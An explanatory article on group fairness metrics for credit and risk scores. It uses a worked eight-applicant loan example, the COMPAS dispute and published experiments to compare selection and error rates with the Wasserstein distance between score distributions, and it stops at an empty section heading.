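# Wasserstein distance as a measure of group fairness, compared with selection rates and error rates

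## What do the usual fairness metrics compare?

Group fairness metrics are statistics for checking whether a predictive model treats groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants, alike. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, succeed in a job or commit another crime. Most of the usual metrics reduce the results to one number per group, such as the share of applicants a bank approves, and compare those numbers. A smaller set of metrics compares the full distribution of estimates in each group, usually by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other.

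### Scores, cut-offs and outcomes

The models give each person a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance of a favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan. The bank chooses a cut-off and lends to applicants who score above it. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the decision rule with the lowest expected loss generally has this form, and the best cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a wrongly granted loan costs the bank as much as a wrongly refused one, and the score is an accurate probability, the best cut-off is 0.5. The chapter also has a credit example in which a defaulter costs the lender six times what a good borrower earns it. A loan then breaks even when the chance p of repayment satisfies p = 6(1 − p), so the lender should approve only people above 6/7, or about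 0.86.

The outcome, which machine learning researchers also call the label, is what actually happens or what somebody records as having happened, and the two can differ considerably. In the US Federal Reserve data behind the credit example, a person counts as a bad risk after falling 90 days behind on any account, or after getting a new collection agency account or public record item. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which tested a score that predicts reoffending, counted new arrests within two years, and an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the favourable outcome, as the data define it.

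Take eight imaginary loan applicants, four in group A and four in group B, and a bank with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Group | Score | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | rejected | defaults |
| A | 0.45 | rejected | defaults |
| A | 0.55 | approved | repays |
| A | 0.60 | approved | repays |
| B | 0.10 | rejected | defaults |
| B | 0.20 | rejected | defaults |
| B | 0.80 | approved | repays |
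| B | 0.90 | approved | repays |

The base rate is 50% in both groups. Unrealistically, the table includes whether the rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. A real bank cannot observe this because it never lent to them, so it needs outside data or a guess to compute some of the rates below.

Two functions each describe a group's scores completely. The distribution function F(t) is the share of the group with a score of at most t. In group A, F is 0 below 0.40 and rises in four equal steps to 1 at 0.60. In group B, it reaches 0.5 at 0.20 and stays flat until 0.80. The quantile function Q(u) takes a rank u, from 0 for the lowest scorer to 1 for the highest, and returns the score at that rank. Each group has four people, so each person occupies a quarter of the ranks. From the bottom quarter to the top, Q is 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 in group A, and 0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90 in group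 B. A person at rank 0.6 therefore has a score of 0.55 in A and 0.80 in B.

With many people, the steps in F are so small that it looks like a smooth curve. The Federal Reserve data cover 174,047 people with credit scores from 2003, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The chapter plots F separately for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and the curves differ strongly by race.

### Rates computed from decisions

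A rate metric uses the decisions and, in most versions, the outcomes, but not how far above or below the cut-off each person scored.

The simplest rate is the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. At a cut-off of t it equals 1 − F(t), and in the example it is 50% (two in four) for both groups. Demographic parity means equal selection rates. The software library Fairlearn measures departures from it as either the highest group's rate minus the lowest, which is 0 for the eight applicants, or the lowest divided by the highest, which is 1 (*Common fairness metrics*).

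The standard complaint about demographic parity is that it doesn't take outcomes into account. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats an objection that Dwork and others had raised in 2012. A lender could approve qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, and still satisfy demographic parity as long as the approval rates matched. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has little data on the second group and so selects poorly from it.

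Hardt and colleagues therefore proposed comparing people who have the same outcome. The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable outcome who get the favourable decision. The false positive rate is the share of people with the unfavourable outcome who get the favourable decision. Both repayers in each group got loans, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. No defaulter got one, so the false positive rate is 0% in both. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups. Equal opportunity is looser and requires only the true positive rates to match. Hardt and colleagues favoured equalized odds partly because perfectly accurate decisions always satisfy it, but can violate demographic parity if one group repays more often than another.

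The words "positive" and "negative" cause confusion in this literature because a false positive can be an undeserved benefit in one paper and an undeserved penalty in another. In the loan example, a positive decision is an approval, so a false positive is a defaulter who received a loan. Analysts who predict default or crime often call the bad outcome positive, so a false positive is a person wrongly marked as a risk.

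Predictive parity compares groups by positive predictive value, the share of people given the favourable decision who turn out to have the favourable outcome. In both A and B, the two approved applicants repaid, so the value is 100% for each group. Positive predictive value is easy to confuse with the true positive rate, which divides by the number of people with the favourable outcome instead of the number who got the favourable decision. If 100 applicants would repay and a bank lends to 10 of them and to nobody else, its positive predictive value is 100% and its true positive rate is 10%.

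| Rate | Among | Share who | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | everyone | get the loan | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | people who repay | get the loan | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | people who default | get the loan | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | people who get the loan | repay | 100% | 100% |

### Calibration

Calibration is a property of the scores and does not depend on a cut-off. Scores are calibrated if, in every group, a share s of the people with score s have the favourable outcome. For example, if a lender's scores are calibrated, 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 repay in both group A and group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give the practical reason for wanting this. If a score of 0.8 went with different repayment rates in the two groups, a lender would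 have an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses "calibrated" in a weaker sense, in which the share of people who repay at each score s must be equal across groups but need not equal s. The difference matters little mathematically, because if scores meet the weaker condition, replacing each one with the repayment share observed at that score produces scores that are calibrated in the full sense.

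Eight applicants are too few to check calibration properly, since each score belongs to one person and the share who repay at that score is either 0 or 1. We can still check that each group's average score equals its base rate, as calibration requires. Here both averages are 0.50, matching the base rates. But if each applicant stood for a thousand others with the same score and outcome, everyone in group A with a score of 0.60 would repay, so that score would be far too low. The 0.90 in group B would also be too low, though by much less.

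Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity once the bank applies a cut-off. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated, the cut-off is 0.5, and every approved applicant in A has a score of 0.6 while every approved applicant in B has 0.9. Then 60% of A's borrowers repay, compared with 90% of B's. More generally, Chouldechova states that whether calibration leads to predictive parity depends on how each group's scores are distributed.

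Models also tend to be calibrated even when nobody aims for it. In a test reported in the textbook chapter, a random forest, a standard machine learning method, predicted income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Without any fairness adjustment, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Passing a calibration check is therefore weak evidence that a developer did anything about fairness.

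### Three families

The literature contains dozens of fairness criteria with overlapping names. Demographic parity, for example, is also called statistical parity, group fairness and equal acceptance rates. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Among these criteria, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan find essentially three conditions. Each is a statement of statistical independence, which means that knowing one fact doesn't help in guessing another.

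| Family | Condition | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | the decision is independent of group | demographic parity |
| Separation | the decision is independent of group, given the outcome | equalized odds, equal opportunity |
| Sufficiency | the outcome is independent of group, given the decision | predictive parity, and calibration if "score" replaces "decision" |

Some metrics test only part of their family's condition. Equal opportunity covers only people with the favourable outcome. Predictive parity, as *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) notes, covers only people who received the positive decision, so a model could satisfy it even if rejected applicants in one group would have repaid far more often than those in the other. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) still uses the same three categories.

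Researchers apply all three conditions to both scores and decisions, often under the same name, though the two uses are not equivalent. If scores are independent of group, so are decisions at any cut-off the groups share. Hardt and colleagues point out that equalized odds also carries over from scores to decisions. But equal selection rates at a cut-off of 0.5 do not imply equal rates at 0.3 or 0.7. Fairlearn therefore defines demographic parity separately for each case. For yes-or-no decisions, it requires equal selection rates. For models that predict a number, it requires the share of people whose prediction is at or above z to be the same in every group, for every z.

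Psychologists studying educational tests had worked out similar criteria by the 1970s, and computer scientists later rediscovered them, but much of the present argument dates from 2016. That May, ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. In data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk (805 of 1,795), against 23% of the white ones (349 of 1,488). The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending, and defended COMPAS on predictive parity. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of the Black defendants rated higher risk did reoffend, as did 59% of the white ones. Flores and colleagues also defended COMPAS, on calibration,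 in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Northpointe objected to the cut-off as well, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that counting only the "High" scores widened the gap in false positives to three to one. Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova then proved that, special cases aside, such criteria cannot all hold when base rates differ, and in these data 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, which distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

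In the loan example, the base rates are equal, the bank makes no mistakes, and every rate is the same in group A as in group B, so an auditor who had only the decisions and outcomes could not tell the groups apart. But their scores are very different, since all four applicants in group A are within 0.10 of the cut-off and everyone in group B is at least 0.30 away from it.

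## Why can groups with equal rates have unequal score distributions?

A group's selection rate, 1 − F(t), depends on its distribution function F only at the cut-off t. The gap between two groups' selection rates is therefore the vertical distance between their distribution functions at t, regardless of the functions' values elsewhere. In the loan example, the functions for A and B are equal at 0.5 because half of each group scores below 0.5. They are equal from 0.45 to 0.55 and then diverge.

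Suppose the bank raises its cut-off to 0.7. Nobody in A now gets a loan, while half of B still does. If the bank lowers its cut-off to 0.3, everyone in A gets a loan and half of B does. No applicant's score has changed, but A is worse off than B at 0.7 and better off at 0.3.

| Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 100% | 75% | +25 |
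| 0.30 | 100% | 50% | +50 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 50% | −50 |
| 0.85 | 0% | 25% | −25 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Error rates also change with the cut-off. At 0.7 the bank refuses both of A's repayers and approves both of B's, so the true positive rates are 0% and 100%, while the false positive rate is still 0% in both groups. At 0.3 the bank approves every repayer, but it also lends to both of A's defaulters and neither of B's, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found the same pattern in a trained model. As the cut-off rose, the gap between groups in false positive rates fell towards zero, while the gap in false negative rates (the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model rejects) rose towards one. A gap near one means the model rejected almost everyone with the favourable outcome in one group and almost nobody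 with that outcome in the other.

The other number that people often compare is the mean score, which uses everybody's score and needs no cut-off. A group's mean score equals its selection rate averaged over every cut-off from 0 to 1. A and B both have a mean of 0.50 because A's higher selection rates at low cut-offs exactly offset its lower rates at high ones. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example. Four people in one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while all six people in the other group score 0.5. Both means are 0.5, yet a cut-off of 0.45 would select one in five from the first group and everyone from the second.

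Developers still train models to reduce the gap in mean scores because the mean score changes smoothly as the model changes. A yes-or-no decision jumps when a score crosses the cut-off and otherwise doesn't respond to small changes in the model, so standard training methods can't easily reduce a gap in decisions.

### Why cut-offs move

This matters mainly because banks can change their cut-offs. The best cut-off depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. It is 0.7 if the bank loses about 2.3 times as much on a defaulter as it earns on a good borrower, and 0.3 if it loses only 0.43 times as much. A change in interest margins, or in how much the bank recovers after a default, would therefore change the best cut-off.

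The cut-off also depends on capacity. In *Decision-centric fairness*, De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025) list marketing budgets, loan-granting capacity and the number of fraud investigators as constraints that vary over time and change the cut-off. The cut-off is often unknown when the model is trained. If all the applications arrive in one batch, the lender can equalise selection rates afterwards by giving each group its own cut-off. De Vos and colleagues argue that this isn't possible if applications arrive continuously while the budget changes, and that retraining the model for every new cut-off may cost too much.

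Thresholds can also change outside lending. Han and colleagues mention colleges, where the numbers of places and applicants change every year, and doctors, who may lower the threshold for a diagnosis when a patient has a family history of the disease. For credit scoring, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, add the lender's appetite for risk and regulators' demands. Sometimes several people use the same score and disagree about the threshold, as ProPublica and Northpointe did over COMPAS.

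### Averaging the gap over every cut-off

One remedy is to average the absolute gap in selection rates over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, weighted equally. In the loan example, the gap is 25 points for cut-offs spanning a total of 0.30, 50 points for cut-offs spanning a total of 0.40, and zero for the rest. The average gap is therefore 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.275, or 27.5 points, although the gap at 0.5 and the gap in means are both zero.

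The average gap ignores which group is ahead at each cut-off, so a group's leads at some cut-offs cannot cancel its deficits at others. Han and colleagues prove that the average gap is never smaller than the gap in mean scores. The two are equal when the same group is ahead or tied at every cut-off. Han and colleagues call the average gap the area between the cumulative distribution function curves (ABCC). The next section explains why it also equals the Wasserstein distance W1 between the two groups' scores.

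*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea in a fairness criterion called strong demographic parity, which requires the groups' score distributions to be identical. The average absolute gap is zero only when they are, because positive and negative gaps can't cancel. Ordinary demographic parity at a threshold of 0.5 is much weaker, and A and B meet it. Both versions ignore outcomes.

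### Equalising selection at 0.5

Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens to the whole distribution when somebody repairs the gap at a single cut-off. They trained logistic regression, a simple and widely used statistical model, on four public datasets:

- Adult has census records for 48,842 people. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and there are four groups by race and sex.
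- Bank Marketing has 41,188 people. The model predicts whether they subscribed to a term deposit, and there are five age groups.
- German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, whom the data class as good or bad risks. The groups are people aged 30 or under and people over 30.
- Communities & Crime has 1,994 communities. The model predicts whether a community's crime rate is high, and there are eight groups by racial make-up.

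They then applied a repair based on Hardt and colleagues' work. It chooses a separate cut-off for each group so that selection rates are equal, then adds a constant to every score in a group to move that group's cut-off to 0.5. For example, if a group's cut-off is 0.3, everyone in it gains 0.2. The bank can then use a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone.

There are three measures of the result. The first adds up the distances between each group's selection rate and the whole population's at a cut-off of 0.5. The second averages this sum over 100 evenly spaced cut-offs. The third, which Jiang and colleagues prefer, averages the gap between each pair of groups over the cut-offs, then adds up these averages. The sums can exceed 1 when there are many groups.

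| Dataset | | Gap at 0.5 | Same gap, averaged over cut-offs | Pairwise gap, averaged over cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | before | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.61 |
| | after | 0.018 | 0.367 | 1.057 |
| Adult | before | 0.413 | 0.426 | 0.806 |
| | after | 0.327 | 0.551 | 1.058 |
| German Credit | before | 0.124 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| | after | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Communities & Crime | before | 0.581 | 1.402 | 7.649 |
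| | after | 0.226 | 0.536 | 2.679 |

On Bank Marketing, the repair removed 87% of the gap at the 0.5 cut-off but made the gap over all cut-offs much larger. Five age groups form ten pairs, so the pairwise figure corresponds to an average gap between two groups of about 6 points before the repair and nearly 11 after. An auditor who looked only at decisions at 0.5 would have called the repair a success, since the gap shrank and the error rate at that cut-off rose only from 9.4% to 9.7%. Averaged over all cut-offs, however, the error rate rose from 13.8% to 18.1%.

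Adult is a weaker demonstration because, although the pairwise gap rose there too, the repair left a gap of 0.327 at the cut-off where it should have produced parity.

Shifting a group's scores to equalize selection rates can widen the average gap between groups because it moves everybody in the group, including the many people whose scores are far from the cut-off. Take two imaginary groups of ten. In group C, eight people score 0.05, one scores 0.35 and one scores 0.55. In group D, eight people score 0.05 and two score 0.60. At a cut-off of 0.5, the bank selects 10% of C and 20% of D, but the average gap over all cut-offs is only 0.03 because eight people in each group have the same score. To select 20% of C, the bank would need a cut-off of about 0.3 for that group, so the repair adds 0.2 to all of C's scores. This equalizes the rates at 0.5, but C's eight low scorers now score 0.25 while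 D's still score 0.05. At any cut-off between those two scores, the bank selects all of C and 20% of D, which raises the average gap to 0.18.

Something like this probably happened on the Bank Marketing dataset. Few people in the data took the deposit, so a logistic regression gives most people low scores. A correction calculated from the few people with scores near 0.5 then pushes the groups' large clusters of low scores apart.

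The same shift can help if one group's scores are lower than another's by about the same amount across the whole distribution. Adding a constant to the lower group's scores then brings the two distributions together, which may be why the gaps in the last two datasets fell on all three measures. The gaps in German Credit fell by more than half.

Correcting the rate at 0.5 during training gave different results from shifting scores afterwards. It reduced the pairwise gap to 0.076 on Bank Marketing and 0.166 on Adult, both far below the unrepaired model's, but on German Credit it increased both the pairwise gap and the gap at 0.5. So a repair at 0.5 may improve or damage the rest of the distribution, and the gap at 0.5 isn't enough to tell which. Jiang and colleagues' penalty on Wasserstein distance reduced the pairwise gap to 0.05 or less on all four datasets.

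### Equalising the mean score

Han and colleagues ran a similar test for the mean. Their main example, ACS-Employment, has 3.2 million records from the American Community Survey, an annual survey by the US Census Bureau, and the task is to predict whether a person has a job. They trained one small neural network in the usual way and another with a penalty on the difference between the mean scores of men and women, and repeated both ten times on different splits of the data.

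The penalty cut the gap in means by 94%, from 6.73 to 0.39 points, but the average gap over all cut-offs fell by only 54%, from 7.12 to 3.30 points. The gap in selection rates at the cut-off in use fell from 5.49 to 1.02. A developer who reported the mean gap, or even the selection rates, would have claimed much more progress than the score distributions show. The average gap varied by well under a point between runs, so chance does not explain the difference.

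The paper's other datasets make it easier to see what the penalty did. All figures are in percentage points.

| Data and groups | Gap in means, before | Average gap over cut-offs, before | Gap in means, after | Average gap over cut-offs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 25.93 | 25.93 | 1.30 | 12.86 |
| Adult, race | 20.03 | 20.03 | 0.81 | 10.79 |
| ACS-Employment, sex | 6.73 | 7.12 | 0.39 | 3.30 |
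| ACS-Income, race | 7.47 | 7.47 | 1.66 | 2.48 |
| ACS-Income, sex | 7.97 | 7.97 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| KDD Census, sex | 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| KDD Census, race | 3.73 | 3.73 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Before the penalty, the gap in means and the average gap across cut-offs agree to the second decimal in six of the seven rows. They can be equal only when no leads and deficits cancel, so one group must have been ahead at practically every cut-off in those models, and the gap in means was a good summary of the difference. The penalty made it a poor one. On Adult, it left the gap in means close to zero but the average gap above 10 points, which is possible only if the group that trailed at some cut-offs led at others by about as much. The model had met its target by raising some scores and lowering others where this was easy, without making the distributions alike. At the decision cut-off, men and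 women in Adult were still 15.6 points apart, down from 21.8.

On ACS-Income by sex and on KDD Census, however, the mean penalty closed most of the gap at every cut-off, so relying on the mean would have led to about the right conclusion.

The ACS-Employment figures evidently depend a lot on how researchers sample and prepare the data. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods with the same lead author, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran ordinary models on the same task with a smaller extract of 378,817 records. The gap between men and women was only 0.60 points in selection rates and 0.56 points averaged over cut-offs, and they advised against using this pairing of task and groups to study fairness at all. The Adult gaps are more consistent across the two papers. *FFB* reports 16.67 points in selection rates and 18.36 averaged over cut-offs, which is lower than in the earlier paper but still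 large.

In the benchmark, the gap in selection rates at one cut-off sometimes overstated the average gap across cut-offs and sometimes understated it. Between men and women in the COMPAS data, the gap was 13.43 points at one cut-off but averaged 5.80 across cut-offs. For KDD Census, it was 3.61 points at one cut-off and averaged 5.20. COMPAS data are hard to predict (the models were right about 67% of the time), so most scores probably sit near the middle, where a small difference between groups moves many people across the cut-off.

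These experiments used logistic regression and small networks, mostly on census data, some of it from the 1990s. More recent work tends to build on their conclusion. Medina-Olivares and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues for the claim that a correction made at one cut-off may not hold at another. They also note that groups with equal average predictions can still differ in their spread, their extremes and the share who would pass at another cut-off. They train their own credit models against the full score distributions, on eight public datasets. This supports the method's usefulness in lending, but it doesn't independently repeat the 2019 or 2023 comparison. The definitions alone show that groups with equal rates can have unequal score distributions, whatever the dataset, but it is much less certain how large these hidden differences usually are in current models.

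### Which cut-offs should count?

Averaging the gap over every cut-off from 0 to 1 gives a cut-off of 0.02 as much weight as one of 0.5. De Vos and colleagues object that this is too strict, because many cut-offs will never be used. A company that can afford to offer a discount only to the tenth of its customers most likely to leave has no reason to care whether men's and women's scores are distributed alike among the rest. De Vos and colleagues propose averaging the gap only over cut-offs that the organisation might adopt, such as those from 0.7 upwards.

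In the loan example, the comparison between A and B depends on the range of cut-offs the bank might use. If the bank is certain to keep its cut-off between 0.45 and 0.55, the two groups have equal selection rates throughout. If the cut-off might be anywhere above 0.7, B's selection rate is always at least as high as A's, and if the cut-off stays between 0.1 and 0.4, A's is always higher.

De Vos and colleagues tested their idea on two customer churn datasets and on Adult. They trained one version of each model to match the groups' scores across the whole range and another to match only the highest scores. At the same level of parity among the highest scores, the second version generally predicted better in that range. The two versions did about equally well when the data had little bias, and the second version's advantage grew as the researchers added bias and narrowed the range. But this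 approach requires someone to say in advance where the cut-off could go. Lenders know this better than auditors do, but they also have an interest in the answer.

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires the same share of each group to score below each cut-off in a chosen finite list. A and B pass if the list is only 0.5, and fail if it includes 0.3 or 0.7. With a single cut-off, the condition is ordinary demographic parity. If the model can output only a fixed set of values and the list includes all of them, the whole distributions must be equal, which is strong demographic parity.

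A small average can hide a large gap in a narrow range of scores. *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers* (2024) therefore proposes using the largest local difference instead. For A and B, the largest gap at any cut-off is 50 points, nearly twice the average of 27.5.

### When the output is a yes or no

If a model outputs only yes or no, with no underlying score, the selection rate completely describes each group's outputs. Write yes as 1 and no as 0, and suppose 30% of one group and 40% of another get a yes. The gap is 10 points at every cut-off between 0 and 1, so the average gap and the gap in means are also 10 points. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han and colleagues accept that equal rates make the yes-or-no decision independent of group. They object only to what can happen when the decision comes from a score and the cut-off changes.

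The exception covers records that contain only decisions, such as who was hired, and models that return only decisions. It also covers the bank's loans, as long as the cut-off stays at 0.5 and nobody uses the scores for anything else. If the bank also sets interest rates by score, the approved applicants in A, at 0.55 and 0.60, will pay more than those in B, at 0.80 and 0.90, even though the approval rates are identical. Describing a group takes more rates when there are more possible outputs. COMPAS has ten levels, so fully describing each group's scores takes nine rates, one for each cut-off a court could choose.

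## How does the Wasserstein distance measure the gap between two groups?

The Wasserstein distance between two groups is the smallest average change in one group's scores that would make their distribution match the other group's. It is also called the earth mover's distance because, if the distributions were heaps of earth, it would be the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. For groups A and B, the distance W1 is 0.275, which is also the average gap between their selection rates over all cut-offs.

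### Pairing the groups

A coupling pairs every member of each group with a member of the other. Its cost is the average distance between paired scores. The eight loan applicants have 24 possible one-to-one couplings, and the table shows two.

| Applicant in A | Partner in B, equal ranks | Distance | Partner in B, opposite ranks | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
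| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.275 | | 0.425 |

No coupling costs less than 0.275 or more than 0.425.

A coupling can also split an applicant among several partners. Each applicant makes up a quarter of the group, a share called the applicant's probability mass. Part of it can go to one partner and part to another, as long as the parts add up to a quarter. If everyone in A is split evenly among all four members of B, the average distance is 0.35. As Jiang and colleagues recount, Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781 and Leonid Kantorovich reformulated it in 1942. Monge's version sends each point to a single destination, while Kantorovich's allows splitting, which is needed for groups of different sizes because four people can't pair off with three.

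For any number p of at least 1, the p-Wasserstein distance is

Wp = (least average of |a − b|^p over all couplings)^(1/p)

where a and b are the scores in a pair. W1 is the plain average distance in the cheapest coupling. W2 squares the distances before averaging and then takes the square root, which returns the result to the units of the score. For W-infinity, the cost of a coupling is its largest distance instead of an average.

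The name "Wasserstein distance" is somewhat arbitrary. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (De Angelis and Gray, 2021) reprints a note by the mathematician Cédric Villani, who calls the name "very questionable". Several people discovered the distance independently in the twentieth century, including Corrado Gini and Kantorovich. Wasserstein, whose name was originally spelt Vasershtein, was interested only in the case p = 1. Statisticians also call the distance Mallows's distance or the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric.

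### Why equal ranks belong together

When each person has a single score, pairing people of equal rank minimizes the sum of the gaps between paired scores, each raised to the power p, for any p of at least 1. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, prove this by looking at pairs that cross, where the lower scorer in one group is paired with the higher scorer in the other. For the applicants at 0.40 and 0.60 in A and those at 0.10 and 0.90 in B, with p = 1, pairing low with low and high with high gives 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, and the crossed pairing gives 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. Uncrossing two pairs never increases the sum. Repeated uncrossing eventually turns any coupling into the equal-rank coupling, so no coupling can have a smaller sum.

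The partners at rank u have the scores Q_A(u) and Q_B(u), which gives a formula with no search over couplings:

W1 = ∫ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)| du, for u from 0 to 1

Each applicant occupies a quarter of the ranks, so W1 = 0.25 × (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30) = 0.275.

Under W1, crossed pairs can have the same total distance as pairs matched in rank order. The applicants at 0.40 and 0.45 in A both score above those at 0.10 and 0.20 in B, so the total is 0.55 whether they are matched in order (0.30 + 0.25) or crossed (0.20 + 0.35). The total of the squared distances is smaller when they are matched in order, at 0.1525 against 0.1625. *OT-FairBoost* (2026), which trains a model against W2, notes that the optimal coupling is unique if no two people in a group share a score. This coupling also stays the same as long as nobody's rank within their group changes.

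### Counting cut-offs

W1 is also the area between the groups' distribution functions:

W1 = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, gives a proof that amounts to counting the cut-offs between paired scores.

1. The distance between two scores is the total length of the cut-offs that lie between them. The cut-offs between 0.10 and 0.40 have a length of 0.30, and a bank using any of them would approve one of the two applicants and reject the other. Such a cut-off splits the pair.
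2. The average distance in a coupling is therefore the share of pairs that a cut-off splits, added up over all cut-offs.
3. At a cut-off t, a share F_A(t) of group A and a share F_B(t) of group B score at most t. Whatever the coupling, the cut-off must split at least the difference between these shares. At 0.30, for instance, nobody in A and half of B are below the cut-off, so at least half the pairs have one partner on each side.
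4. The equal-rank coupling never splits more than this. If the rank u is below both F_A(t) and F_B(t), both partners score at most t, and if it is above both, both partners score more than t. The cut-off splits only the pairs whose ranks lie in between, and their share is |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|.
5. So the smallest possible average distance is |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| added up over all cut-offs, which is the area between the curves.

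Both formulas compute the same area, one with horizontal slices and the other with vertical slices. The horizontal slices are strips 0.25 high, one per applicant, with lengths of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30. The vertical slices give the previous section's sum over cut-offs, 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.40. Both add up to 0.275.

Since |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| is the gap in selection rates at cut-off t, this area is also the average gap over all cut-offs. Jiang and colleagues describe W1 as the expected gap when the cut-off is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1. Their proof assumes smooth, invertible distribution functions, but real samples have step functions, which are neither. Wu's proof doesn't need this assumption, so the equality also holds for a sample of eight applicants.

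Jiang and colleagues also interpret W1 as the average share of decisions that would change if each member of A received the score of their partner in B, which would give A the same distribution as B. A decision changes only if the cut-off lies between the old score and the new one. For a random cut-off, the probability of that is the distance the score moved, so the applicant who goes from 0.40 to 0.10 has a 30% chance of a different decision. Averaged over the group, 27.5% of decisions change, and no other way of giving A the distribution of B changes fewer on average.

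The share of A whose decision changes varies with the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, half of A loses a loan, and with 0.7, half of A gains one. At 0.5 nobody's decision changes. If A's members took the scores of their opposite-rank partners instead, a cut-off of 0.5 would reverse every decision in A and still approve half the group.

Both readings depend on scores running from 0 to 1, and rescaling the scores can change W1. On a scale with separate levels, the integral becomes a sum. For the ten COMPAS levels, W1 measured in levels is the sum of the selection-rate gaps at the nine possible cut-offs. Dividing it by nine gives the average gap.

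Since W1 is an average over pairs, an analyst can also see which scores contribute most to it. Han and colleagues plotted the contributions for a model of income trained on American Community Survey data. One group had an excess of scores around 0.5 and 0.9, which the optimal coupling moved to around 0.2 and 0.6. *Everything is Relative* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown, 2021) goes further and uses the coupling to trace differences back to individual people. Tracing differences this way needs care, because partners have equal ranks but may differ in everything else, including income and debts.

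### Computing the distance by sorting

For two groups of the same size, the calculation consists of sorting each group's scores, subtracting the two lists position by position, and averaging the absolute differences. If the groups differ in size, the ranks must be divided into strips within which neither group's score changes. For example, if the applicant in B who scored 0.20 withdraws, each remaining member of B occupies a third of the ranks, while each member of A still occupies a quarter.

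| Ranks | Share of ranks | Score in A | Score in B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 3/12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 1/12 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/12 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 2/12 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 to 3/4 | 1/12 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 3/12 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Multiplying each distance by its share of the ranks and adding the results gives W1 = 3.70/12, or about 0.308. A third of the mass of the applicant at 0.45 goes to 0.10 and the rest goes to 0.80. Copying each member of A three times and each member of B four times would make two lists of twelve and give the same distance.

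Groups of n and m people need at most n + m − 1 strips. *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) describes an equivalent method, which sorts all the scores together, multiplies each gap between neighbouring scores by the difference between the two groups' distribution functions in that gap, and adds up the products.

The shortcut works only when each person has a single score. When people are compared on several features at once, they have no natural ranking, and finding the optimal coupling becomes a linear programme with one variable for every possible pair. Two groups of 10,000 people each would need 100 million variables. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the running time of every known exact method grows faster than the cube of the group size.

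### W1, W2 and W-infinity

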